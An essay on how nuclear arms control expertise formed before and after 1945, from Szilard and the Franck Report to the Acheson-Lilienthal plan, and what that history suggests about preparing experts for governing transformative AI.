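# Nuclear arms control expertise after 1945 and what it implies for AI governance

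## What is the nuclear precedent, and why is it applied to AI?

Nuclear arms control is the body of treaties, institutions and technical methods that governments have used to try to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Its specialists include strategists who study how to prevent a nuclear attack, diplomats who negotiate limits, seismologists who look for tremors from underground tests, and inspectors who audit stocks of uranium and plutonium. Most of them took up the subject only after the atomic bombings of Japan. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat this history as a precedent, usually as a source of models for treaties and agencies. It may also help show whether it is worth training experts and building institutions for a dangerous technology if they will be ready only after the technology is.

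In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements, as the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission* recounts. The nuclei were splitting, a process physicists soon named fission. The United States built bombs on this principle and dropped two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, though an American intelligence report earlier that year had judged mid-1953 the most likely date, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. In 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile, a weapon able to reach another continent in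 about half an hour. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, though France and China never signed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 58 other states signed it when it opened for signature, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

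Much of the arms control system that followed has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference that year. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that governments probably can't rebuild the treaty-based approach now that China is becoming a nuclear peer of the United States and Russia.

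### Basic terms

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium able to sustain a chain reaction in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Producing it is slow, expensive and hard to hide, so much of nuclear governance consists of tracking it. This is the main work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency uses a system of accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

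Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked first. A large arsenal does not guarantee this ability. If all of a country's bombers are on a few airfields, an enemy might hope to destroy them in one surprise attack and suffer nothing in return.

Disarmament reduces or abolishes weapons. Arms control is cooperation between rivals to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, and it need not remove any weapons. One example is the "hotline" of 1963, a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders to reduce the risk of accidental war. The two aims can conflict. A supporter of disarmament wants to scrap a missile that can survive a surprise attack, but a supporter of arms control may want to keep it because its owner has less reason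 to fire early in a crisis.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises people who apply the nuclear case to AI for often conflating two activities. The IAEA checks inside a state that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian. In treaty verification, each state judges whether the other's observed behaviour fits what both agreed. The test ban negotiations show how verification can limit what a treaty covers. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. The treaty left out underground tests. The same commentary points out that neither figure came from a seismologist and that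 both were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept.

### Why people compare AI with nuclear weapons

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison has been the most popular. American officials use it to call for speed. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others use the comparison to call for restraint. Hundreds of AI and policy experts signed a statement that treated controlling AI as being as important as preventing nuclear war, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, cited the International Atomic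 Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent before the US Senate in 2023.

AI is compared to nuclear technology partly because both came out of scientific research, have civilian and military uses, and have set great powers competing. Both also depend on finite physical inputs, which an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls fortunate. The scarce input is fissile material for nuclear weapons and compute for AI, meaning the specialised chips and computing time that developers need to train and run their systems.

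The comparison matters most for AI systems more powerful than today's. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, sets the threshold for transformative AI at the ability to cause changes on the scale of a civilisation, such as doubling the global rate of technological progress. The arrival of transformative AI is the counterpart of August 1945, the point at which the technology exists and works, but nobody may be able to date it to a particular month. Ord compares the approach to walking up a mountain into a cloud, where the mist thickens gradually and the walkers cannot say at which step they entered it.

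Critics point to many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A nuclear weapon does one thing, while AI is software with uses across the whole economy. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses the difference in ownership, since governments develop and closely guard nuclear weapons while private companies drive AI. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed everybody what a nuclear war would mean.

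In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, grants the last point but doubts the story behind it, in which the shock of 1945 persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop it. Even with two ruined cities as evidence of the danger, governments took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority. Röhrlich also rejects the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where that line ran, and negotiators and technicians had to work it out. If so, experts built some of what looks like a natural advantage of the nuclear field.

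### What researchers have drawn from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this literature and covers 43 works. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, reports and policy briefs, then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no explicit recommendations, and works that argued only for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons. These criteria would probably have excluded an essay that argued only that the comparison is misleading. The sample is therefore good evidence of how scholars use nuclear history when they find it useful,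 but it can't reliably show how many of them find it useful.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One group covers the early development of nuclear technology and the first attempts to govern it, from the discovery of fission to the failed American proposals for international control after the war. These authors disagree about secrecy. Some think the physicists' attempts at it brought some limited benefits, while others point out that Soviet spies got through anyway, or argue that secrecy damages the trust needed for cooperation.

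A second group deals with international security and strategy. Its best-known work is the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts deterrence to AI. Each power would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races with models of patent races and find that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

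The third area is international institutions and agreements, where verification is the recurring problem. Software is hard to inspect, so many of these writers propose monitoring chips, much as the IAEA monitors fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede that the parallel has limits. Chips emit no detectable radiation, and once a company has trained a model, others can copy it.

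The remaining works concern domestic safety regulation and draw on nuclear power stations more than on weapons. They recommend, for example, that AI developers be required to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as reactor operators are. Hatz calls this group quite optimistic.

Hatz argues that, across all four areas, writers use the analogy in three ways that remain valid despite the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. First, they borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, to describe competition between rivals. Second, they draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control, which it saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan for AI with the same flaw could also be rejected. Third, they use it to broaden the range of policies people will consider, since an international monopoly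 over a dangerous technology sounds less outlandish to people who know that governments seriously discussed one in the 1940s. On this view, critics are wrong to reject the analogy because AI and nuclear weapons differ, since there is also something to learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI.

This is a fair defence of the uses that Hatz describes. But the four areas cover early governance attempts, strategy, institutions and safety regulation, and leave out how the expert community formed. The review mentions expert communities only in passing, in a list of things that may help where formal verification proves intractable. How the nuclear specialists emerged, where they learned their trade and how long that took are questions that concern the period between the first proposals of the 1940s and the agencies and treaties that later became models.

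McNamara treats the scientists, officials and industry specialists who shaped nuclear arms control as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and goals and carry them into policy. McNamara thinks AI needs one too, but worries that its members have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes had. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes an attempt to start such a network. In April 2026 more than 100 experts from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry met at Pacific Grove, California, to discuss how AI bears on nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers want restraint to come before the technology settles into forms that are hard to restrict. They took inspiration from the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, twelve years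 after Hiroshima, and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear dangers.

### An argument about late preparation

Suppose that a student starts a doctorate on how to verify AI agreements, or a donor founds an institute for the purpose, and transformative AI arrives before either is ready. The nuclear case suggests that the effort need not be wasted. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

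1. Most of the expertise in governing nuclear weapons formed after the weapons had arrived.
2. That expertise changed outcomes for the better.
3. There was time for it to form.
4. The period after transformative AI arrives will offer similar time, and a similar need for human experts.

The conclusion is that preparation for governing AI keeps some of its value even if it matures late. It could still be worth much less than the same work done early, and the argument gives no reason to wait.

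In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord illustrates the historical premises with a story about bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut the number of bombers that threatened each other's territory, and each needed proof that the other had done it. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces in the open, where the other side could see them from above. This simple method was still useful decades after 1945. Ord argues that such ideas come to people who have worked on a problem for a long time, and that those who declare AI agreements impossible to verify have often thought about the problem for less than a day.

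One anecdote cannot establish the second premise, however, that experts changed outcomes. That would require comparing what governments did with what they would have done without the advice, and nobody can observe the latter. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, but fear and luck could explain much of that. The third premise, that there was time, is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, one day short of eighteen years after Hiroshima, and the NPT almost five years later. Nothing guaranteed that time, though, and we can count those years only because the world survived them.

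The fourth premise predicts that events after the arrival of transformative AI will move slowly enough for people to finish doctorates, and that AI systems will not do the experts' work better than the experts. Either prediction might be wrong, and the argument fails if one of them is. Hatz's defence of the analogy does not help here, because a concept or a caution can be useful when two cases differ, but this premise is a claim that they will be alike. Ord defends slow projects on the separate ground that nobody knows when transformative AI will come, but expects plans that mature after it to suffer significant disruption.

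The remaining premise, on which the others rest, is that most of the expertise came late. Whether this is true depends on what counts as expertise. Subject-specific expertise is knowledge about governing one particular technology, such as how to detect a nuclear test. Transferable expertise is knowledge from an older field that people can apply to a new problem, such as naval strategy, economics or seismology. Nuclear specialists now claim to have transferable expertise for AI. *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) argues that their experience of managing escalation and building norms between rivals equips them to help govern it. The physicists, economists and strategists of 1945 may have had transferable expertise for governing the bomb. Nobody before that year had practised telling a nuclear explosion from an earthquake, but seismologists had spent decades learning how waves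 travel through the ground. The more one credits the later achievements of arms control to this older knowledge, the less the nuclear case looks like an example of starting late.

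## What relevant expertise existed before August 1945?

Before Hiroshima, almost nobody outside the secret bomb projects knew that there would soon be an atomic weapon to govern. A handful of people inside the projects wrote about how to govern it from 1939 onwards, and some of what they wrote is still sound. Naval negotiators, arms inspectors, mathematicians and historians also had relevant experience and methods, but very few of them knew about the projects.

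### What the insiders foresaw

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it because he saw its military uses. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Szilard wanted to persuade Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish anything that pointed to a chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each seen the possibility. Szilard then pressed Fermi to stay silent, but Joliot-Curie's group in Paris went ahead with two papers in *Nature*. The second, on 22 April, gave a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project immediately afterwards.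 A voluntary ban on publication could work only if every capable laboratory joined.

Szilard turned to the American government instead. He and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the committee first met on 21 October, with Szilard present. Its job was to find out whether uranium had military uses, and the question of how to control them came later.

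In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham explained to the British government how a small amount of uranium could destroy the centre of a city. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) said they were not competent to judge the bomb's strategic value, but they offered five conclusions about it. One was an early statement of deterrence, which held that no shelter could protect people on a large scale, so the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. They therefore concluded that Britain should start production at once, even if it never intended to attack with the weapon. They also thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because the wind would spread radioactive material that would kill large numbers of civilians.

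They also suggested that Britain could find out whether Germany was building a bomb by watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, looking for German purchases of uranium abroad, and keeping track of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They were less reliable on technical matters than they expected. They estimated that a bomb needed about a pound of uranium-235, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained roughly 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. They also never asked whether Britain's bombs would survive a German attack, as they would have to for deterrence to work.

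Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who headed the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard had the physicist George Thomson set up a committee to investigate. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not be members, though Thomson made them consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The committee's 1941 report helped push the United States into a full bomb programme. The memorandum's remarks on counter-threats did not lead to a comparable inquiry into strategy.

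Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready and to open talks on controlling it. He proposed this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum that July, he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security", words he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that Bohr called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but gave no specifics on verification, raw materials or what would happen to existing weapons.

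Churchill heard Bohr out with obvious irritation, while Roosevelt was encouraging. In September 1944 the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated text of it, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a copy. Churchill replied with a photograph of the agreement, which an officer had flown out for the purpose (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

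Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who ran American wartime research, independently reached a view close to Bohr's. Bush learned only afterwards that Roosevelt had been negotiating with Churchill about the bomb's future. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that the president had not consulted the Americans who had studied the matter. On 30 September 1944, Bush and Conant sent Stimson their analysis. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg read it as an attempt to talk senior officials out of the belief that Britain and America could keep a monopoly.

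Bush and Conant predicted that other countries could catch up within three or four years, and warned that much more powerful hydrogen bombs might follow. They proposed sharing scientific information with all countries while keeping manufacturing and military details secret. An international organisation would have free access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. Stimson was unsure about the proposal, and neither he nor Bush forwarded it to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Some of it reached the next president, Harry Truman, on 6 June 1945, when Stimson described a possible control committee with complete power to inspect and admitted that the Soviets might not agree.

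Bush and Conant borrowed from other fields. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Biological Warfare* that Bush had worked on radio regulation in the 1920s and that Conant knew both chemical warfare and the regulation of rubber. They also considered the licensing of narcotics as a model for domestic research. In October 1944 Bush suggested starting with germ weapons, which officials could discuss more openly. He thought that if biologists everywhere exchanged their results and met at regular conferences, a large secret programme would have a fair chance of being discovered. Bush called this an "entering wedge" for the larger problem. Wellerstein objects that inviting scientists to a conference does not verify compliance, since a state can run a hidden programme with scientists who are willing to lie.

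A committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the metallurgist Zay Jeffries, finished a "Prospectus on Nucleonics" in November 1944. Most of it dealt with research and industry, but its political section argued that a lead in weapons would bring no lasting security and called for an international authority with police powers. It went to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, and had no visible effect on policy.

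A second Chicago committee went further. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years and that no country could corner the world's uranium. They also argued that a larger arsenal would not bring safety, because a rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, the only protection they saw was to scatter American industry and population until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. They did not consider protecting retaliatory forces, which later strategists considered essential.

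The Franck Report proposed more practical controls than Bohr had. International agents stationed at the mines could ration uranium ore so that no country obtained enough for bombs, though this would also prevent nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors kept exact accounts of every pound of uranium. The IAEA's safeguards later relied on the same kind of accounting.

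The committee also opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later, a panel of four leading project scientists advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Manhattan Project officials inked out sentences in every copy of the committee's report, and most readers first saw a censored version in May 1946.

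These scientists predicted how long the American lead would last better than Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, according to the Department of Energy, but it needed only four. The scientists were partly right for a reason they had not allowed for, because Soviet spies shortened the work. They also recognized the limits of their expertise. Franck and colleagues wrote that control needed study by statesmen and international lawyers, and asked for experts to examine the dispersal of cities.

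### Experience from older fields

Diplomats had negotiated limits on major weapons before 1945. At Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their battleship fleets. The American and British fleets could each total 525,000 tons and the Japanese fleet 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty had no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. American negotiators knew how low a ratio Japan would accept because codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

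The limits held for over a decade, but competition moved to cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. A 1930 treaty closed part of that gap. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the system lapsed at the end of 1936. Anyone who had studied this history knew that rivals could agree on numerical limits, that they would build whatever the agreement left out, and that a dissatisfied power could leave.

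Allied officers had gained experience of intrusive inspection in Germany. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. An Allied commission with several hundred officers supervised the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and stayed until 1927. German officials often knew of visits in advance and hid weapons. The more serious evasion took place abroad, where the inspectors had no authority. German engineers designed submarines through a front company in the Netherlands, and the army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union.

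The inspectors detected many violations, but their governments grew less willing to act on them. Detecting violations therefore might not stop them, which is a harder problem than the technical one that concerned Bush and Conant. Franck and colleagues insisted that no paper agreement would be enough, but they cited neither the German inspections nor the naval treaties.

Aviation had prompted more ambitious plans. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that defenders could not stop bombers and that civilians would break under attack, so a country had to strike first and hardest. By 1945 the war had discredited much of this, because defenders had shot down bombers in large numbers and people in heavily bombed cities had kept working. The atomic bomb revived the argument, since a single aircraft that got through could now destroy a city.

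Between the wars, fear of bombers also led to proposals for international control of aviation, some of which included an international air police. Zaidi and Dafoe consider these efforts the next best analogy to the early plans for controlling atomic energy. How much the atomic scientists borrowed from these proposals is uncertain. Wellerstein thinks Szilard was enthusiastic about the air police, probably from reading H. G. Wells, but that Bohr, Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists largely developed their ideas on their own.

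The war produced operations research, the use of scientific methods to improve military decisions. At the RAF's Coastal Command, researchers noticed that aircrews set depth charges to explode at about 100 feet, although the submarines they had the best chance of hitting were still near the surface. With a much shallower setting, the same aircraft and explosives sank more submarines. The method was to collect combat data, find the most harmful assumption, and test a change. Analysts who later applied this method to nuclear war had no such data, so they had to use calculations and guesses instead.

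Game theory seemed to offer a way to reason about conflict without past cases to draw on. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) deals with situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, a convoy can sail north or south, and a submarine can wait on only one route. A convoy that always sails north is easy to intercept. If it tosses a coin, it avoids the submarine half the time whatever the submarine does, and the submarine can keep it from doing better by tossing a coin too.

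Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game of pure conflict has a solution of this kind. If V(x, y) is the first player's average payoff when the players choose their moves with probabilities x and y, then

max over x of min over y of V(x, y) = min over y of max over x of V(x, y).

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to. The theorem does not fit nuclear rivalry, because both sides lose from a war and so share an interest in avoiding one. For games with shared interests, the 1944 book mostly assumed that players could make binding agreements, which hostile states cannot count on. Analysts at RAND, the research organisation that grew out of the wartime air force, later had to adapt the theory.

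### Did security studies begin in the 1930s?

Historians disagree about whether the academic study of strategy was also ready to be applied. Ekbladh (2011) argues in *Present at the Creation* that American security studies began with the collapse of international order in the 1930s, well before the Cold War. His account centers on Edward Mead Earle, a historian who ran a seminar at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Earle wanted to bring several disciplines together on security, influence the public and give the United States a "grand strategy". With money from foundations, above all the Carnegie Corporation, he brought in promising scholars for long stays. The seminar produced *Makers of Modern Strategy* in 1943, and many of its members went into government and the armed forces.

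The political scientist Robert Vitalis disputed Earle's importance. Ekbladh (2012) restates the criticism in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*: Earle never wrote a major book of his own on strategy, the seminar was a two-hour meeting, and scholars elsewhere, notably at Yale, were working on similar questions. Many academics with no connection to Earle also went to wartime Washington. Vitalis asked whether the field would have developed much the same way if Earle had remained an isolationist.

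Ekbladh replies that people can shape a field by finding money and training others, and that the seminar was in practice an institute. Yale studied strategy as one part of international relations, while Earle's programme was devoted to it, and Yale later recruited two of Earle's people, William Fox and Bernard Brodie. Ekbladh dismisses the question about an isolationist Earle as a parlour game, but this is too quick, because to say that Earle changed the field is to make a claim about what would have happened without him. Still, the dispute matters less for the history of nuclear expertise than it seems to, because if Vitalis is right that many others were doing similar work, there was more relevant scholarship before 1945 and Earle deserves less of the credit.

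Baldwin (1996), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, supports the earlier origin with evidence that doesn't depend on one man. Fox and Brodie both contributed to the research project, begun in 1926, that produced Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* (1942). However, Wright treated war as a disease to cure, and few scholars between the wars studied military force as a tool of policy. That changed quickly once the Second World War began. By 1941 Columbia University had a course on war and national policy, which Brodie helped to design, and at least five other universities developed similar courses during the war. But Baldwin places deterrence theory in the decade after 1955, so before the bomb the universities had people who could think about strategy but no theory of nuclear strategy.

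Brodie published *Sea Power in the Machine Age*, a study of how inventions such as steam engines, armour and submarines had changed naval warfare and the balance between states, in 1941. *A Layman's Guide to Naval Strategy* followed in 1942. The earlier study was good training for judging a new weapon because it taught him to ask what defences might appear and which countries would gain. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well Read Wonk* (2012) describes naval history as a good perspective for thinking about atomic weapons. Brodie could first apply it to them in August 1945, and within a year he had edited *The Absolute Weapon*, an early book on what the bomb meant for strategy.

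A few people worked in both fields. Von Neumann worked on the design of the plutonium bomb, and Patrick Blackett, a leader of British operations research, sat on Thomson's uranium committee. Most later specialists had no such access. Carl Kaysen, for example, spent part of the war in London as an economist choosing bombing targets and worked on the test ban in the Kennedy White House almost twenty years later.

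The field's careers, its open debates and most of its detailed knowledge therefore did begin after 1945, but its specialists did not start from nothing. People had written about deterrence, international inspection and uranium accounting before the first test, and those who later developed these ideas had often spent years learning a method in another field. Secrecy also explains much of the delay. In 1943 Brodie and Kaysen did not know that nuclear strategy existed as a subject, so they did not choose to start late, and their example is weak evidence about what people can achieve when they know a technology is coming and put off preparing for it.

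## What did the first experts achieve in 1945 and 1946?

After Hiroshima, the people who had thought about the bomb in secret got a chance to shape policy, and many newcomers joined them. By March 1946, a small group advising the State Department had drawn on wartime work to write a detailed plan for international control, but the plan failed. In the same months, a few Yale scholars who had played no part in building the bomb wrote an argument for deterrence that proved far more durable.

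### The atomic scientists' movement

In the autumn of 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratories formed local associations. That November the associations joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, which had roughly 3,000 members in 1946. Scientists in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about the new weapon. The lobbying depended on far fewer people. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, counts thirty-odd scientists who went to Washington between October and December 1945.

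In polls in September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. The scientists argued that there was no single secret to steal, because the basic physics was public and the rest was industrial skill and money. Their argument had little effect on public opinion.

The movement's clearest success came in its first big fight, which was over domestic law. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have given the armed forces a strong role in running atomic energy. Most of the project's scientists opposed it, although Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 strengthened the supporters of military control, but in August Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill that put a civilian Atomic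 Energy Commission in charge.

The historian Barton Bernstein judges that in 1946 American scientists gave far more energy and thought to civilian control than to analysing their government's plans for international control. There were too few of them to do both well. They also had more prestige with the public than access to decision-makers. George Kennan, a diplomat who specialised in the Soviet Union, found them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman disliked Oppenheimer from their first private meeting, in October 1945, and kept him at a distance afterwards.

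### Why the planners chose ownership over inspection

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, then needed a position to present to it, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee handed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them and had to teach most of the others the subject.

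The consultants worked almost full-time for a little over seven weeks and visited the secret plants. At first they thought they could only list some options with their strengths and weaknesses, but by the end they agreed on one. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

The first experts started with the same idea as most people, a treaty banning atomic weapons and inspectors to enforce it, and concluded that this could not work on its own. Much of the work needed to make a bomb is also needed to build a power station, so inspectors at a permitted plant would have to find out what its owners intended to do with the product. By one estimate, guarding against theft at a single plant that separated uranium-235 by diffusion would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question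 people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and perhaps students, worked.

The consultants also doubted that good people would become inspectors. They thought that pure policing would attract the kind of men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the technology and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Every government would still be competing for uranium and suspecting its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

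Their solution was to take the dangerous work away from governments altogether. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb, which were obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, and making that into a weapon. The plan was to work in these steps:

1. An international Atomic Development Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes over the mines by purchase or lease.
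2. The Authority builds and runs all the plants that make fissile material. It also does all the research on atomic explosives, so that nobody can overtake it.
3. It leases fissile material, in a form unsuitable for bombs, to countries that want research reactors or power stations. It licenses these reactors and inspects them lightly, using engineers who can also give the operators useful advice.
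4. It spreads its own plants and stockpiles among many countries so that none has a large advantage.
5. If a government seizes the plants on its territory, everybody knows at once what it is doing, and its rivals have similar plants on their own soil.

This made the inspectors' task much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove its owner's motive.

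However, the Authority could not stop a seizure. Barnard and colleagues expected any United Nations guard at the plants to be little more than symbolic. Their plan offered a warning early enough for other countries to respond. They did not spell out the most likely response, which was for those countries to seize their own local plants and start making bombs. The plan therefore relied on a kind of deterrence, since a government that broke the agreement would soon face rivals about as close to a bomb as it was.

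The consultants left diplomats the hard question of how to schedule the stages in which the United States would give up its bombs and plants. They argued that the order and timing could determine whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.

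### The trouble with denaturing

The line between safe and dangerous work depended partly on the hope that fissile material could be spoiled for bombs but not for reactors. Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" it by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. Chemical methods cannot separate isotopes, so a government would need an elaborate plant to undo the mixture. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

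Critics, including Groves, soon attacked denaturing as impractical. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves called together leading project scientists to judge how much safety it offered, and the State Department issued a statement on 9 April, twelve days after publishing the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing highly speculative and write that history has not borne it out. Their criticism applies most strongly to plutonium, because a competent designer can make a bomb from almost any mixture of its isotopes. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238, however, is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again.

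Barnard and colleagues had admitted that a government could remove the denaturant and that new discoveries might shift the line between safe and dangerous. But they were counting on denatured fuel to keep about half of all atomic power under national control. Without it, the Authority would have had to run many more power stations or inspect them much more closely, and governments would have had more to object to.

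### What the plan owed to wartime thinking

Wartime ideas reached the 1946 plan mainly through people who had worked on both. Bush and Conant were on Acheson's committee. In November 1945 Bush had given Byrnes a fuller version of their wartime proposal, with three stages added. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information, then an inspection system would grow as countries revealed their materials and plants, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes took a modified version to Moscow that December. The 1946 plan kept the stages but no longer made inspection the main safeguard.

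Oppenheimer brought in many of the atomic scientists' ideas, and the emphasis on cooperation between scientists of different countries resembles what Bohr had urged in 1944. Oppenheimer had also served on the wartime panel that advised on using the bomb. That panel had written an unpublished survey of peaceful uses of atomic energy, consulting Zay Jeffries among others. The consultants used this survey to argue that an agency with interesting work would attract better staff than a police force. A committee of Manhattan Project experts, chaired by Manson Benedict, helped them see how much an inspection system would have to cover.

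It is harder to show that the Franck Report had any influence. It too proposed controlling uranium at the mine, but this is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who knew that bombs needed uranium might have had the same idea.

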